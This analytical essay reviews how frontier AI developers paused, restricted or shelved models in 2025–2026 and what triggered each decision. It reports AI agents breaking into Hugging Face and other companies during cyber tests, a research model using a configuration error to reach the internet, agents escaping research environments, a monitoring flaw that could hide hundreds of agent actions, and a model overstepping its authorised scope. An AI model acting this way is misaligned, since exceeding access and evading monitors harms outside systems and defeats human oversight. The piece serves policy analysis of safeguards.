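Since May 2025, frontier developers have repeatedly added safeguards, restricted or shelved releases, and paused training. These decisions show which triggers developers respond to in practice. The table sorts fifteen of the decisions by main cause. *Threshold* means the developer got a result that its framework had already tied to a response. *Incident* means a model did something unauthorised outside its test environment. *Test* means a model or safeguard fell short in the developer's own checks. *Judgement* means the developer gave no trigger.

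| Cause | Date | Developer | Reading or event | Decision | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 helps with weapons | Release with ASL-3 safeguards | Still in force |
| Threshold | 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent may be High in biology | Release with extra safeguards | No end date |
| Threshold | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex may be High in cybersecurity | Release with extra safeguards | No end date |
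| Threshold | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity | Pause Astra work that misses stricter security standards | Until engineers upgrade each environment |
| Threshold | 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Release with the strongest cyber features restricted | No end date |
| Threshold | 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Models meet the AI-research threshold | Policy requires monitoring and security research | Ongoing |
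| Incident | July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Agents break into Hugging Face | Pause training of models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Incident | August 2026 | Anthropic | Models reach outside systems during tests | Suspend some cyber evaluations and pause riskier training | Several weeks |
| Incident | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Research model gains limited internet access | Pause training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
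| Test | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra oversteps its authority | Shelve the October release | No new date given |
| Test | Disclosed 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Misuse filters fall below its standard | Pause general release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve |
| Test | Disclosed 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Testing and monitoring are unfinished | Limit internal use of a frontier model | Not stated |
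| Judgement | February 2026 | Anthropic | Considers Mythos too dangerous for the public | Hold the model back | About four months |
| Judgement | By 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | No incident; a higher safety standard | Delay pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |
| Judgement | 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | None stated | Wait before using new models for capability research | 14 days per model |

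Thresholds mostly changed the terms of a release. Only one of the six, Astra's in August, visibly delayed work, and it came weeks after an incident. The rarity of delays isn't necessarily a failure, because a developer whose safeguards are ready on time has no reason to stop.

### Thresholds

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a developer preparing early. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for the ASL-3 safeguards it was already building. The plan had four layers against misuse: controls on who gets which kind of access, real-time filters on questions and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered ways around the filters. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections 219 days later.

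Anthropic acted because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, as it could with earlier models. It hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed it. Anthropic had written down its response beforehand, but eight days before the release it loosened the standard for security against insiders.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, or the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High capability level, but it treated both as High to be safe. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already required OpenAI to have safeguards in place before releasing a model at that level.

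OpenAI had a rule that Critical models need safeguards during development, but those safeguards weren't fully in place for Astra. Almost 16 months after publishing the rule, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in mid-August that only some of Astra's training and evaluations met the company's new security standards. Many workloads stayed paused while engineers moved them to better-protected environments. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

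OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, 183 days before its 7 August warning about Astra. A developer that started the 240-day safeguard from the earlier examples on the day of that rating would have finished on 3 October, 57 days after the warning. To finish by 7 August, it would have had to start by 10 December 2025, before any OpenAI model had received a High cyber rating. The published framework did not specify an evaluation result that should prompt a developer to start the work.

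Anthropic's AI-research threshold had less visible effect. Under the company's policy, meeting it calls for monitoring and security research but doesn't require Anthropic to withhold a model, so the threshold can't serve as a release trigger in its current form. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it told investors that it had met the threshold. Those releases were consistent with the policy.

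### Incidents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later restored some of this work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security attributes the August measures to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, so a threshold was also partly responsible.

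OpenAI had anticipated this kind of danger but had set no trigger for it. Its 2025 framework listed "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards" as research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. Only the three tracked categories had High and Critical levels.

OpenAI wrote a more precise rule after the break-in. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost any use of tools by Astra.

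This is a good trigger because staff know what to do when the evidence is unclear. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and false alarms add more. If monitors raised 300 serious alerts a week, all of them false, and staff cleared 98% in time, the company would pause six activities a week unnecessarily. That would be tolerable if each restart took an hour, but much less so if it took a day.

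The rule also depends on monitoring detecting the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

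In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The August rule called for pausing the affected activity, but OpenAI went much further and paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. That condition isn't measurable, so only OpenAI could say when it had been met.

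The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

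These repairs were substantial, but OpenAI did not say what standard it had met until after the restart. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". That wording does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. After repairing the holes a test finds, a developer has to repeat the test to see whether the repairs worked. A written exit condition could require a second test of a stated length in which agents find no undetected way out.

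OpenAI also replaced the short pause with an open-ended restriction. Frontier training now runs without internet access, using stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, which is a good reason to contain them more tightly than released models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't described those safeguards.

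Anthropic had similar failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that an error during cyber tests with an outside partner left the test environment online. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. By comparison, OpenAI now gives its staff half an hour to clear an alert. Anthropic suspended some pre-release cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

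Stopping evaluations is understandable when they caused an incident, but it also removes the measurements that thresholds depend on. OpenAI paused evaluations in September too. If a company stops testing for six weeks on the fast trajectory, its newest models could have time horizons about 39% longer when testing resumes. The company should therefore treat the pause as a reason to limit wider use of new models until then.

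An incident doesn't reliably lead to a pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins during cyber tests at Google and Meta. Google's model got into three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after inquiries from *The Wall Street Journal*. KTVU mentions no pause at either company, though a short list of incidents could easily omit one. Without a rule written beforehand, similar incidents can lead to an 11-day halt at one company and no public change at another.

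### Failed tests

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results stopping a release. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

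The problem was what the model did without permission, but the High and Critical levels measure dangerous abilities, so a model could stay below every capability threshold and still be unfit for release. The reports include no pass mark that the model missed or would have to reach later, so the decision seems to have depended on how OpenAI's leaders weighed the results.

A developer can set a pass mark, but showing that a model meets it takes a lot of testing. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it oversteps its authority in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. To be 95% confident of this, the developer needs about 3,000 independent test tasks with no violations. Even then, a model that does a million tasks a day could commit up to 1,000 violations daily. The developer therefore also has to consider how widely people will use the model and how much harm each violation could do.

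Anthropic similarly paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

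The first pause has a sensible trigger, since it will end when a particular safeguard improves. Anthropic hasn't published the required standard, though, so outsiders can't tell how much the filters must improve. The limit on employees' use is unusual because most public decisions concern releases.

### Decisions by judgement

News reports often confuse these two holds with a third decision, to delay the training of Anthropic's next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes them. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Delaying pretraining protects better against theft than holding back a finished model, because there are no new weights to steal until training begins.

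According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had happened. Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

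The delay fits Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Anthropic's policy didn't require the delay, but since April it has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks it should. No published measurement triggered the delay or will end it. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Tech Trenches objects that the delay can't be checked, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. This criticism of the dates is fair, but Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in the prospectus carries legal risk.

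The six-week delay probably does little to slow AI progress. Lifland reports that, in his group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training, so it matters more whether six weeks is long enough for that work. Six weeks is only about 6% of a two-year security upgrade, so it can be long enough only if the work is nearly finished or the extra staff greatly speed it up.

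The 14-day wait has no stated cause either, but once Anthropic has adopted it, it works like a trigger because finishing a new frontier model starts the wait. During that time, the company can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

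This is the only measure in the table with a fixed length, and it doesn't require measuring a dangerous ability. Its weak point is the exemption for safety work, because Anthropic decides which research qualifies. For instance, a method that makes models easier to correct might also make them more useful and speed up later research. An embedded evaluator could check the company's classifications, but Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic hasn't said who will do this.

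Investors didn't seem to punish Anthropic for the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show that caution is commercially harmless, because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay and, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic had warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, and OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

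### Decisions to go ahead

The table overstates how often a worrying result leads to a stop, because a company that pauses has something to announce, while one that goes ahead usually just releases the model. Suppose a company gets 12 worrying results in a year, stops after three and goes ahead after nine. If it announces all three stops but explains only one of the nine decisions to go ahead, outsiders see it stop in three cases out of four, when it actually stopped in one out of four.

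Anthropic did explain one decision to go ahead. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold at the time for fully automating entry-level AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it liked. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

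That promise was a useful trigger because it is much easier to agree that a model is clearly more capable than its predecessor than to agree that it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic did the safety analysis whether or not its disputed judgement about the threshold was right. This approach suits a report, which takes fairly little effort, but if a company applied it to a demanding safeguard, every ordinary improvement could trigger that safeguard.

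Publicity is also a poor measure of a decision's size. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and that Amodei explained this months later in a social media post. He wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The six-week training delay received a long essay and much wider coverage. Companies keep most internal plans private, so a decision that looks like pure judgement may have followed a written rule that only employees have seen.

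### Triggers that scenarios could have supplied

No company has publicly said that a set of scenarios led to any of these decisions. Scenarios could probably have supplied a trigger for some of the decisions where the published frameworks had none.

Containment is the strongest case. A team running a reverse stress test could start with "Our agents have broken into another company" and work back to possible causes. It would soon think of a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Such configuration errors contributed to the incidents at Anthropic and Meta and to OpenAI's September incident. In the fast scenario, models that are good at hacking spend months inside the company before release, so their environments have to be secure before the models arrive.

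A developer could have decided to start securing its research environments when a model first reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had that result 156 days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It later completed much of this work in weeks, so 156 days could well have been enough to prevent or limit the attack. Hindsight makes this trigger look more obvious than it was, but OpenAI had already named autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as areas to investigate.

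With scenarios, OpenAI could also have set an earlier date for starting its Critical-level safeguards. A steady-progress scenario might have put a year or more between the first High rating and the first Critical one, and a fast scenario perhaps six months, which is about how long it took. By comparing those six months with the time needed to upgrade the research environments, its planners would have seen that the work had to begin before the first High rating.

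Anthropic could have tied its training delay to the next model's expected abilities, by promising not to start pretraining any model likely to pass its AI-research threshold until it had protected its weights against named kinds of attacker. If progress had stalled, the next model wouldn't have been likely to pass the threshold, and training could have started in November. If progress had been fast, the company would have known months earlier that security could delay the run, and could have moved staff sooner. Anthropic was still moving more than 100 people on 30 November, at least 35 days after it had decided on the delay.

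Scenarios would have helped much less with GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that oversteps its authority is unsafe to release whether AI progress stalls or accelerates, so OpenAI mainly needed a pass mark, which required deciding how much unauthorised behaviour it would accept.
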